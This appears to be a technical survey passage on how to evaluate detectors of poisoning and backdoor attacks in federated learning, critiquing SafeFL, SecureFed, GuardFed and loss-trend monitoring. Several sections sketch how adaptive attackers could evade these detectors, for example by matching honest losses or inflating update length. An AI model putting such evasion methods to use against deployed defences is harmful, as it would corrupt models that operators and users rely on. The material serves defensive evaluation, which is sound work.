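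The attack success rate (ASR) measures the harm from a backdoor, but a model without a backdoor can also score above zero. If the attacker's target label is "bird" and a tenth of the test pictures show birds, a perfect model scores 10% when the tester includes those pictures. *FedRecover* (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2022) leaves out inputs whose correct label is already the target. The tester also needs the ASR of a model trained without attackers for comparison, because optimised triggers such as A3FL's can make even that model predict the target label.

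A model that has learned nothing can have an ASR of 100%. In the FLForensics experiments on tweets, FLTrust's model had an accuracy of 49.4% both without an attack and under each of three attacks. The tweets had only two labels, so the model was probably giving every tweet the same one. The ASR was 100% under all three attacks, whose target label was "negative", but a model that always predicts "negative" would have the same ASR without any attackers.

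Main-task accuracy, measured on ordinary inputs, shows whether the model is useful, but it can stay just as high when the model has a backdoor. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* reports that, on CIFAR-10 with plain averaging, accuracy was 83.7% without an attack and 84.3% under ALIE, even though ALIE's attack success rate (ASR) was 96%.

The tester should also measure accuracy with the defence running and no attackers present, since operators bear any loss of accuracy all the time. In the same experiments, accuracy without an attack fell from 83.7% under plain averaging to 81.1% under FLTrust, 77.4% under FLAME and 75.5% under the median. FLAME reduced accuracy by 6.3 points but lowered the ASR of the scaling attack only from 68% to 64%.

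### Why detection and damage belong together

An attacker can pass a detector by doing nothing, so a high FNR alone is not evidence of harm. FLForensics missed every attacker when the trigger was 2×2 pixels, but the ASR was only 0.1%. With a 3×3 trigger, the ASR rose to 14% and FLForensics caught all the attackers.

A low FNR also doesn't prove that the model is safe. A detector that catches 19 of 20 attackers has an FNR of only 5%, but under plain averaging the remaining attacker may still plant a backdoor by scaling up its update, if the detector isn't sensitive to the update's length.

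Whether one missed client is enough also depends on how the server combines the updates that pass. On MNIST, Cao and colleagues tested attackers who escaped detection and enlarged their updates to make up for those who were caught. If two of 20 attackers remained, for example, each would multiply its update by 100 instead of 10. The ASR stayed low, but the server used a trimmed mean that dropped the 20 highest and 20 lowest values of each weight, which would have removed the extreme values of a few attackers. With 40 attackers and no detector, the ASR had reached 100% under the same rule. A tester should therefore measure the damage from missed clients under plain averaging as well as under the federation's own rule.

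To see how detection and damage interact, the tester can run an attack at several strengths and plot both. Strength may be the factor that enlarges an update, the share of poisoned data or the number of rounds with an attack. The following made-up example assumes that the damage is proportional to the number of attackers who pass:

| Accuracy lost if every attacker passes | FNR | Accuracy lost with the detector |
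|---|---|---|
| 0 points (no attack) | – | 0 points |
| 2 points | 100% | 2.0 points |
| 4 points | 95% | 3.8 points |
| 6 points | 50% | 3.0 points |
| 8 points | 15% | 1.2 points |
| 10 points | 0% | 0 points |

An attack of intermediate strength does the most damage to this server, even though weaker attacks are harder to detect. A paper would report a perfect detector if it tested only the strongest attack, and a useless one if it tested only the weakest. The most useful single result is the peak of the last column, 3.8 points, because an attacker who knows the detector would choose that strength. The curve should also include the row without an attack, since false positives can reduce accuracy even then.

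*Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* contains the data for part of a real curve. The attackers ran the scaling attack on CIFAR-10 in randomly chosen rounds and trained honestly in the others:

| Chance of attacking in a round | ASR | FNR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 68% | 0% | 0% |
| 80% | 61% | 5% | 0% |
| 50% | 55% | 10% | 1.3% |
| 20% | 20% | 35% | 1.3% |

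Attackers who attacked less often were harder to detect but did less harm. The paper describes this as a dilemma for the attacker, but with a 50% chance of attacking, the attackers kept most of their attack success rate and two of the 20 escaped detection. None of them deliberately avoided the rounds that the server saved, so a better-informed attacker might do more harm at the same false negative rate.

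These ASRs were also measured before the server removed any clients, because FLForensics works after training. To complete the curve, a tester would have to retrain the model without the flagged clients at each strength and measure the ASR again.

A higher attack setting on the horizontal axis does not always do more damage. Attackers who were active in every second round reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 73%, compared with 68% for those active in every round. The tester should therefore compare settings by the damage they do without a detector.

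### What detection errors cost when the server repairs a model

A detector often needs many rounds to reach a verdict, and by then the attackers may have poisoned the model. The server can remove the flagged clients and train again from the beginning, but this repeats all the clients' work. FedRecover is a cheaper repair. During the original training, the server saves every global model and every client's updates. It then starts again from a new model without the flagged clients, and estimates what each remaining client would have sent:

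$$\hat g_i^t = g_i^t + \hat H_i^t\,(\hat w_t - w_t) .$$

Here $g_i^t$ is the client's saved update, $w_t$ the old global model and $\hat w_t$ the repaired one. The formula resembles FLDetector's prediction but uses a separate curvature estimate $\hat H_i^t$ for each client. To keep errors from building up, the server requests real updates in the first rounds (the warm-up), at regular intervals, in the last few rounds and whenever an estimate contains an unusually large value.

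The FEMNIST experiment by Khan and colleagues, mentioned earlier, had 240 honest clients and 60 attackers. With an FPR and FNR of 30%, the server removes 72 honest clients and keeps 18 attackers.

| Global model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No attack | 82% |
| Attacked, no repair | 66% |
| Repaired without detection errors | 74% |
| Repaired, FPR and FNR of 30%, 10 warm-up rounds | 67% |
| Repaired, FPR and FNR of 30%, 20 warm-up rounds | 70% |

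With ten warm-up rounds, the repaired model was only one point better than the poisoned one. However, the detector's errors do not explain the whole gap between 67% and 82%. FedRecover lost about eight points even without them, because its estimates are less accurate on complex data, so the errors cost about seven more. (Another passage by Khan and colleagues puts the error-free repair 11 points below the original model, which would leave about four points for the errors.)

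The experiment raises both error rates together, so it cannot show whether missed attackers or lost honest clients did more damage. Cao and colleagues varied the two rates separately, from zero to 50%, and got a more favourable result. FedRecover was almost as accurate as complete retraining, except under plain averaging when the FNR was 40% or more. But their retrained model used the same misjudged clients, so missed attackers harmed both models. The comparison therefore measures the accuracy lost through FedRecover's estimates, but not the accuracy lost through the detector's errors. To measure the second loss, a tester needs a third model, retrained on all the honest clients and no attackers.

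### Clients and classes behind the average

Global accuracy can rise while accuracy for one client falls sharply. Suppose a children's hospital holds 2% of a federation's test data, and the global model is 80% accurate there and 85% accurate elsewhere. A detector then removes the hospital. Accuracy falls to 40% on its patients and rises to 86% on everyone else's, so overall accuracy rises from 84.9% to 85.1%.

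Only two of the 50 papers that Khan and colleagues surveyed report results for individual clients. In their own tests on FEMNIST, clients' accuracies varied widely around the global figure, and under attack most clients fell below it. After a repair based on a detector no better than chance, with an FPR and FNR of 50%, every client's accuracy was below the poisoned model's average of 66%.

Overall accuracy can also be misleading when some classes are much more common than others. Khan and colleagues trained a model on CIFAR-10 with the trimmed mean, then removed 90% of the examples from every class except one and repeated the test:

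| Measure | Balanced, no attack | Balanced, Stat-Opt | Unbalanced, no attack | Unbalanced, Stat-Opt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 71% | 43% | 68% | 48% |
| Average of the class accuracies | 71% | 43% | 52% | 27% |
| Accuracy on the class left complete | 76% | 17% | 86% | 64% |

Under attack, the model had higher overall accuracy on unbalanced data than on balanced data (48% against 43%), but lower average accuracy across classes (27% against 43%). Overall accuracy was higher because one class made up more than half of the unbalanced data, and the model's accuracy on that class held up fairly well. Accuracy on the other nine classes averaged only about 23%.

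### Which honest clients a detector removes

The FPR doesn't show which honest clients a detector flags, and on non-IID data they tend to be the ones with unusual data. For example, the simplified version of FLForensics had an FPR of 12.5% on CIFAR-10 under the scaling attack, flagging ten of the 80 honest clients. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* attributes such errors to honest clients with many examples of the attacker's target label, like the clients with many bird pictures in the earlier example.

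Removing these clients could do much more damage than one would expect from an FPR of 12.5%. The experiment used the FCJ split with a bias of 0.5, so the roughly ten clients assigned to each class together held half of its training examples. If the ten flagged clients were all assigned to the same class, the server would lose half of that class's examples by removing a tenth of all clients, compared with about a tenth of the examples if it removed ten clients at random.

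The tester can check for this by calculating the FPR separately for clients with common and unusual data. In a simulation, the tester knows every client's mixture of classes. Recording how often the detector flags each honest client also helps, because a 5% FPR per round may mean that every client occasionally misses a round, or that the same 5% never contribute.

### Success over rounds

Many backdoor papers report the ASR of the final global model only. If the ASR alternates between 90% and 10%, the result then depends on whether training stopped in an even or an odd round. Chen and colleagues propose averaging over the last tenth of the rounds and reporting the variation as well. For the last $m$ of $T$ rounds, these are

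$$\mu = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=T-m+1}^{T} \text{ASR}_t, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=T-m+1}^{T} (\text{ASR}_t - \mu)^2} .$$

In the alternating example, the mean is 50% and the variation is 40 points. An attack with a steady ASR of 50% has the same mean but no variation. Chen and colleagues use the same calculation for main-task accuracy and for the accuracy lost to an untargeted attack. Several of the backdoors they tested had a high average ASR but varied strongly on four of the six data sets.

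Their published formula needs a small correction. With 100 rounds, it adds up the results of rounds 90 to 100, which is 11 rounds, but divides by 10, so a backdoor that always works would have an average ASR of 110%.

The last tenth is a sensible choice if the operator uses only the finished model. But a keyboard app may send users new versions while training continues, and a backdoor that peaks halfway through and then fades would still affect them. So the tester should keep the results of every round and also report the backdoor's peak.

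A detector's final false negative rate (FNR) does not show how long attackers went undetected. A detector that identifies every attacker in round 900 of 1,000 ends with an FNR of zero, but the attackers have had 900 rounds to poison the model. Recording the round in which the detector first flags each attacker measures this delay.

### Computing and storage

A defence can save work for the clients by giving more to the server, so a single figure for overhead can be misleading. Cao and colleagues measure FedRecover's savings by the share of rounds in which a client computes no update. With their default settings and 2,000 rounds, a client computes about 20 updates in the warm-up, 198 at regular intervals and 5 at the end. This saves 89% of its work, close to the 88% they report. The measure leaves out the server's storage, which Khan and colleagues put at about 200 gigabytes for a test on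 MNIST.

How much a method appears to save also depends on the alternative. Khan and colleagues compared FedRecover with ordinary retraining using the same amount of communication. With real updates in 20% of the rounds, FedRecover reached about 76% accuracy, while 40 rounds of retraining reached about 80% and needed no stored history. But retraining in fewer rounds can require more computation in each round. When Cao and colleagues had clients train on 50 batches per round, retraining needed 35% less communication than FedRecover but more than 30 times as much client computation.

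Readers can check storage figures by multiplying the number of saved updates by the size of the model. In its test on fruit photographs, FLForensics saved 4,000 updates, from 40 clients over 100 rounds. The stated model, ResNet-50, normally has more than 23 million weights and takes about 94 megabytes, so the updates should need about 376 gigabytes. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* reports 22.2 gigabytes. The same calculation matches the paper's figures for CIFAR-10 and MNIST, so the fruit experiment may have used a smaller model.

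### A minimum set of numbers to report

To separate the effects of the attack and the detector, a tester needs four runs: with and without the attack, each with and without the detector. A useful report contains at least these results:

- **Verdicts:** the number of honest and malicious clients, and how many of each the detector flagged, per round and over the whole training. Readers can calculate the FPR, FNR, precision and detection accuracy from these counts.
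- **False alarms without an attack:** the same count for honest clients alone, divided by how unusual their data is.
- **Damage:** main-task accuracy in all four runs and, for a backdoor, the ASR in all four.
- **Attack strength:** the FNR and the remaining damage at several strengths, for off-the-shelf and adaptive attacks, with the worst case marked.
- **Clients and classes:** the average accuracy over classes and the accuracy of the worst-served tenth of honest clients, including those that the detector removed.
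- **Time:** the average and variation over the last tenth of the rounds, the peak, and the round in which the detector first flagged each attacker.
- **Cost:** server storage, server computing time, and the extra computation and communication for each client, with the size of the model and the number of clients.
- **Repeated runs:** the result of each run as well as the average.

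## Judging a published claim that a detector works

Most readers of a detector paper will never rerun its experiments, but they can still work out what kind of attacker the detector faced. It helps to take notes in this order:

1. Write down the detection score and the rule that turns it into a verdict. If the rule always flags a fixed share of the clients, calculate the best accuracy it could possibly reach.
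2. Find out what the attacker knows, keeping knowledge of the detector separate from knowledge of the honest updates.
3. List the attacks, note beside each one which rule its designers tuned it to evade, and pick out the strongest.
4. Check whether any attack has this detector's score in its objective or its constraint. The paper should give a formula, or at least describe one.
5. Note who designed that attack and who ran it.
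6. Check whether the paper measures harm to the global model in the same runs as the detection errors, and whether it shows plain averaging under the same attack.

Searching a paper for the word "adaptive" can't replace looking for the formula, because the four papers examined below all use the word, but in different ways. One uses it to name an attack, another to describe attackers who alternate between honest and malicious behaviour, and the other two to describe the defence.

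### Four recent detectors

Earlier sections described two of the four detectors: SafeFL, which tests clients' models on synthetic data, and the loss-trend monitoring of Bhaskar and colleagues, which tracks the losses that clients report.

*SecureFed* (Kavuri, Mhatre and colleagues, 2025) gives each client a trust score with three parts. The first measures how unusual the client's update looks after principal component analysis compresses it to a few numbers. The second is the loss of the client's model on a data set held by the server, and the third is the length of the update. The server uses the score to sort clients into three zones and gives each zone a different weight in the average.

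Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *GuardFed*, want to protect fairness as well as accuracy. (They are a different group from the Li and colleagues who proposed the autoencoder.) The server trains a reference model on a small clean data set extended with synthetic examples. Client $n$ then gets the score

$$\text{Trust}_n = \max(0, \cos(\Delta_n, \Delta_0)) \cdot e^{-\tau\, \text{Fair}_n} ,$$

where $\Delta_0$ is the server's own update and $\tau$ sets how heavily unfairness counts. $\text{Fair}_n$ is the gap between two groups, such as men and women, in how often the client's model correctly predicts a positive outcome. The server averages only the updates whose score is above a threshold.

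| | SafeFL | SecureFed | GuardFed | Loss-trend monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection score | Loss on synthetic data | Unusualness, loss on server data and length of the update | Agreement with the server's update, lowered for unfairness | Change in the reported loss |
| What the attacker knows | Everything, including all honest updates | Not stated | Not stated for the detector; attackers can coordinate | Not stated |
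| Strongest attack | Optimised attack by Shejwalkar and Houmansadr | Label flipping | New attack on accuracy and fairness together | False loss reports |
| Aimed at this score? | Claimed, but with no objective or constraint | No | No | No |
| Who designed the attack | Other researchers | Other researchers | The detector's designers | The detector's designers |
| Detection errors reported | Accuracy, FPR and FNR | A detection rate only | None | None |
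| Harm measured | Accuracy and ASR | Accuracy | Accuracy and fairness | Accuracy |
| Plain averaging under attack | Not in the main tables | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The four papers are a small sample from a search for recent detectors, so they can't support a percentage for the whole field. None of them describes an attack that tries to keep the detector's own score within the accepted range. This leaves the detectors untested against such an attacker, but it doesn't show that they would fail.

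### What SafeFL's adaptive attacker was trying to do

SafeFL has by far the broadest evaluation of the four. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* tests it on five image data sets against eleven attacks and compares it with ten other defences, seven of them detectors. By default, 30% of the clients are malicious, and every client takes part in every round, with the malicious ones attacking each time. Further tests vary the share of malicious clients from zero to 40%, let the server select as few as 20% of the clients, and give each client only three of the ten classes.

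One of the eleven attacks is called "Adaptive attack". The paper says that the attacker knows all the clients' models and the server's method, including SafeFL, and uses this knowledge to design an attack. It says only that the implementation follows the methodology of Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021), who also devised Dyn-Opt. That methodology could produce a truly adaptive attack, since Dyn-Opt looks for the largest harmful shift that a given rule accepts, and the rule could be SafeFL. But the paper doesn't say that SafeFL was the rule used, and its description of the attack never mentions the loss on the synthetic data, which is the one number an attacker has to control.

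The results suggest that the attackers were not controlling their models' losses. The paper plots the losses of honest and malicious models in round 750 under six attacks, including the adaptive one, and reports that the malicious models' losses are significantly higher. An attacker who had searched for the largest shift SafeFL would accept should have ended up with losses close to the honest ones.

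A low false negative rate (FNR) against an attacker who supposedly has full knowledge is a reason to look more closely at the attack. An attacker with full knowledge can always pass, if necessary by sending an honest update. If a detector catches almost all such attackers, they either weren't trying to pass or put doing harm ahead of hiding. For example, SafeFL-CL (the variant that clusters the losses) labelled 95% of clients correctly under the adaptive attack on CIFAR-10 and missed very few attackers. In a well-built adaptive test the FNR is usually high, and the result that matters is how much harm the undetected attackers did.

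Under the attack, the global model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 21% with median aggregation and 14% with trimmed-mean aggregation, compared with 78% with SafeFL-ML, the variant that flags every loss above the median. The test is good evidence that SafeFL stops a strong attack that defeats two standard aggregation rules, but it provides little evidence about how SafeFL would perform against an attack designed to evade it.

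The server builds its synthetic examples from the first 25 or so global models, and in these experiments every client received all of those models. An adaptive attacker can therefore run the published procedure to make its own set of 100 examples. This set will differ from the server's, but training on either set must move a model along the same path. Each malicious client then trains its model to do harm while keeping its loss on these examples no higher than that of an honestly trained model.

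SafeFL-ML also gives an attacker more influence the lower its loss is, because it weights the clients that pass in inverse proportion to their loss. Suppose 99 honest clients have losses of about 1 and a single attacker gets its loss down to 0.1. The attacker and 49 honest clients pass, and the attacker gets 10/(10 + 49), or 17%, of the weight in the average, while each honest client gets less than 2%. A network with hundreds of thousands of weights can memorise 100 examples and still be wrong about everything else, so this attack looks feasible, though someone would have to run it to find out how much damage it does.

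### Checking whether the numbers fit together

Detection accuracy can be calculated from the FPR, the FNR and the share of attackers, so a reader can check a results table for consistency in a few minutes. In SafeFL's main table, FLDetector has an accuracy of 70%, an FPR of 100% and an FNR of zero on the STL-10 image dataset when half the attackers use Stat-Opt and half use the distributed backdoor attack (DBA). With 30% attackers, a detector with those error rates would flag every client and have an accuracy of 30%, not the reported 70%, which is the accuracy of a detector that flags no clients.

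The table evidently swaps the FPR and FNR columns. For SafeFL-ML under the adaptive attack on CIFAR-10, it lists an accuracy of 89%, an FPR of 20% and an FNR of 7%. With 30% of the models malicious, those rates would give an accuracy of 0.3 × 0.93 + 0.7 × 0.80, or 84%. Swapping them gives 0.3 × 0.80 + 0.7 × 0.93, or 89%, which matches the listed accuracy. Other rows where the two rates clearly differ also match after the swap.

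The labels matter because the paper draws conclusions from them. For instance, it takes DeepSight's FPR of 45% against the mixed attack on CIFAR-10 as a sign that DeepSight tends to misclassify benign clients. If the columns are swapped, DeepSight instead missed 45% of the attackers, which calls for a different remedy.

A second check is whether the reported accuracy is possible under the published verdict rule. SafeFL-ML flags half the clients in every round, so with 30% attackers its accuracy cannot exceed 80%. The main table reports between 87% and 100% in every test with attackers. With 10% attackers the limit falls to 60%, but the paper reports 94% under Stat-Opt. These results must have come from a different rule or from a way of counting verdicts that the paper does not explain.

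A third oddity is that, in the tests with different numbers of clients, the results for two mixed attacks are identical in 44 of 45 cells. The first attack combines DBA with Stat-Opt, and the second combines DBA with the scaling attack. FLDetector's accuracy against the second attack with 100 clients is 87% in these tests but 69% in the main table, for what should be the same experiment. Somebody probably copied one block of results over another.

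None of this shows that SafeFL performs badly. SafeFL-CL doesn't flag a fixed share of clients, so the 80% limit doesn't apply to it. Swapping two columns also leaves its accuracy unchanged. But a reader who wants to rely on the error rates should first ask for the code and the list of verdicts.

### A test in which the attacker gives itself away

Loss-trend monitoring has the weakest evaluation in the table. Bhaskar and colleagues trained on MNIST with five clients for 20 rounds. One client was malicious and attacked by falsifying the training loss it reported. Final accuracy was 84% with their method and 41% with plain averaging, the only other method they ran.

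The attack makes the detector's score look abnormal, which is nearly the opposite of what an adaptive attack does. An attacker who did only this would be easy to catch, but there would be no reason to catch them.

The cause of the drop in accuracy is also unclear. Plain averaging never uses the reported losses, so a client that falsifies its loss but otherwise trains honestly can't harm the model. Either the malicious client did something more, or the low accuracy had another cause, such as the uneven division of the data. A result without an attack would have helped to tell these apart, but the paper gives none. It also omits the false positive rate, the false negative rate and the threshold values, so another researcher could not reproduce the verdicts from the text.

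Bhaskar and colleagues claim robustness against adaptive attackers, meaning clients that switch between malicious and honest behaviour. Their evidence is that a flagged client's weight stays low for several rounds, but this follows directly from the counter they built in. They describe no run in which an attacker timed its attacks around the counter or reported believable losses.

### New attacks that are not aimed at the detector

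Kavuri and colleagues tested SecureFed on MNIST with IID data, 20 clients and three rounds of training. The attackers flipped the labels of one class. With 30% of the clients malicious, SecureFed raised accuracy from 92.7% to 93.1%, a gain too small to mean much without repeated runs. With 48% malicious it raised accuracy from 84.4% to 92.5%, which is a real improvement if it holds up. (48% of 20 clients is 9.6, so the actual number of attackers is uncertain.)

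The precision and recall above 0.9 in SecureFed's table measure how well the global model recognises digits, although the text introduces them as measures of how well the system isolates malicious clients. Plain averaging, which flags no clients, has the same precision of 0.95 as SecureFed when there is no attack. The only figure about detection is a rate of 75%, and without an FPR, readers can't tell how many honest clients the server penalised to achieve it.

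An attacker can also exploit SecureFed's trust score. The third part of the score is the length of a client's update divided by the longest update of the round, so longer updates earn more trust. If a malicious client sends an update ten times as long as any honest one, it scores 1 on this part and every honest client scores 0.1 or less. The other two parts may still expose it, depending on how the server weights them. Label flipping doesn't test this weakness, because the length of the update comes from ordinary training. Kavuri and colleagues acknowledge a related limit. They tested only IID data, and they expect that treating divergent clients as malicious will be less reliable when the data varies more.

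The dual-facet attack that Li and colleagues introduced with GuardFed is not an adaptive test of it, though a reader could easily mistake it for one, because the attack takes no account of GuardFed's trust score. They designed it to damage accuracy and fairness at once, which exploits a gap in older defences that protect only one or the other. In the split version, some malicious clients flip a sensitive attribute in their data, such as sex or race, while others distort their updates with the attack from *Fall of Empires*.

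Li and colleagues measured harm with more care than the other three papers. They point out that a useless model can look perfectly fair because it treats everyone equally badly, and they count a fairness result only if accuracy is above a minimum (60% on COMPAS, a data set on reoffending, and 80% on Adult, a data set on income). Each round used 20 of 100 clients, and 20% were malicious. The table shows the results of the split attack when all clients held similar data:

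| Method | COMPAS: accuracy | COMPAS: fairness gap | Adult: accuracy | Adult: fairness gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 55.5% | not valid | 78.4% | not valid |
| Median | 65.7% | 0.211 | 83.4% | 0.020 |
| GuardFed | 65.8% | 0.048 | 83.7% | 0.051 |

GuardFed is much fairer than the median on COMPAS and equally accurate, but the median is fairer on Adult. An ordinary robust rule from 2018 kept its accuracy on both data sets, so the part of the attack aimed at accuracy was not a hard test for GuardFed. The paper also doesn't report how often GuardFed misclassified clients, even though GuardFed accepts or rejects every client in every round, so the server must have had these decisions.

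An attacker could exploit what the trust score doesn't measure. Cosine similarity ignores length, and GuardFed averages the accepted updates at full length, whereas FLTrust first rescales them to the length of the server's own update. The fairness part of the score ignores accuracy, and a model that predicts "will reoffend" for everybody has a fairness gap of zero. A malicious client could therefore look for an update that partly agrees with the server's direction, makes the model give everyone the same answer, and is 20 times as long as an honest one. An adaptive test of GuardFed would have to determine whether such an update exists, which depends on the threshold and the model.

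### What shared test software can and cannot fix

Results for the same detector can differ so much between papers that a comparison table means little on its own. BackdoorIndicator labelled every client correctly against DBA on CIFAR-10 in SafeFL's tests, but most of the clients it flagged in BackFed, the test software of Dao and colleagues, were honest. FLDetector had an accuracy of 73% against ALIE on CIFAR-10 in SafeFL's tests and zero when re-tested in the paper that introduced FLForensics.

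The settings differed too. SafeFL's tests had more attackers than BackFed's and used all clients in every round instead of a random selection. In SafeFL's description of training, each client also computes only one gradient per round, which suits FLDetector better than the longer local training in the re-test. Any of these differences could change a result, and a reader can't tell which did.

Shared software removes this kind of doubt by testing methods under the same conditions. BackFed runs backdoor attacks and defences with the same data, client selection and scoring, which allowed Dao and colleagues to find the coding errors and scheduling effects described earlier. TFLlib, by Chen and colleagues, also simulates differences in clients' devices and connections, and several attacks were weaker under those conditions.

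Neither set of published experiments fills the gap in the audit table, because the attackers in BackFed did not take the defence into account and the attackers in TFLlib faced no defence.

An attack library could include a search for attacks on new detectors, since it can't contain finished attacks on detectors that haven't been published yet. Stat-Opt and Dyn-Opt both require only knowing whether a rule accepts a given update. A tool could take any detector as a function, shift the malicious updates along a harmful direction, check whether they pass, and repeatedly halve the range of shifts to find the largest one that passes. Ten such steps narrow a range of 10 to about 0.01. For a detector that keeps a history, the tool would have to replay several rounds at each step. This adaptive attack would be crude because it tries only one direction at a time, but it would let designers run a first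 adaptive test on every new detector with little effort.

### Why adaptive tests are missing

None of the four papers explains why it left out an attack on its own detector's score, or lists the omission as a limitation. SafeFL's designers list privacy as a limitation, Kavuri and colleagues list IID data and verdicts based on a single round, and Li and colleagues list their reliance on tabular data and binary attributes. Bhaskar and colleagues come closest, since they plan to study colluding attackers and fake clients. Any explanation for the omission is therefore partly guesswork, though some guesses are better supported than others.

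SafeFL's main table covers nine detectors, counting both variants, under seven conditions on five data sets, which makes 315 combinations of 1,000 to 2,000 rounds each. Running one more attack on SafeFL alone would have added little computation, so lack of computing power is not a convincing explanation for leaving it out.

The effort of designing the attack is a better candidate. The adaptive attacks on FedDet and MESAS were both hard to get working, and Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences, which shows that even defence designers who make the effort often test against attacks that are too weak.

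The usual results table format may also discourage adaptive tests. Researchers compare detectors by running the same attacks against all of them, with one attack per row. A truly adaptive row would need a separate attack for each detector, which means nine attacks in SafeFL's case. Readers could then ask whether the designers had attacked rival detectors harder than their own. Running one published attack against every detector and labeling the row "adaptive" is much simpler. The layout of SafeFL's table and the missing objective suggest that this is what happened there.

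Designers may have an incentive to test their own detector less thoroughly, because breaking it could leave them with a weaker paper or none at all, and they decide how long to keep trying. Zhang and colleagues and the designers of MESAS did attack their own work, so the incentive alone does not determine whether designers attack their own detectors.

Readers also can't tell from the papers what reviewers ask for. SafeFL appeared at a security conference, ASIA CCS, with a three-sentence account of its adaptive attack. Its reviewers evidently accepted that account, but they may have asked for more, and one acceptance doesn't show what reviewers require in the rest of the field.

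Khan and colleagues and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* already recommend some remedies. The thirteen broken defences suggest another, having someone other than the detector's designers design the attack. Outsiders would need the detector's code, its thresholds and its verdicts from the original runs, all of which the designers can publish even if they never attack the detector themselves.
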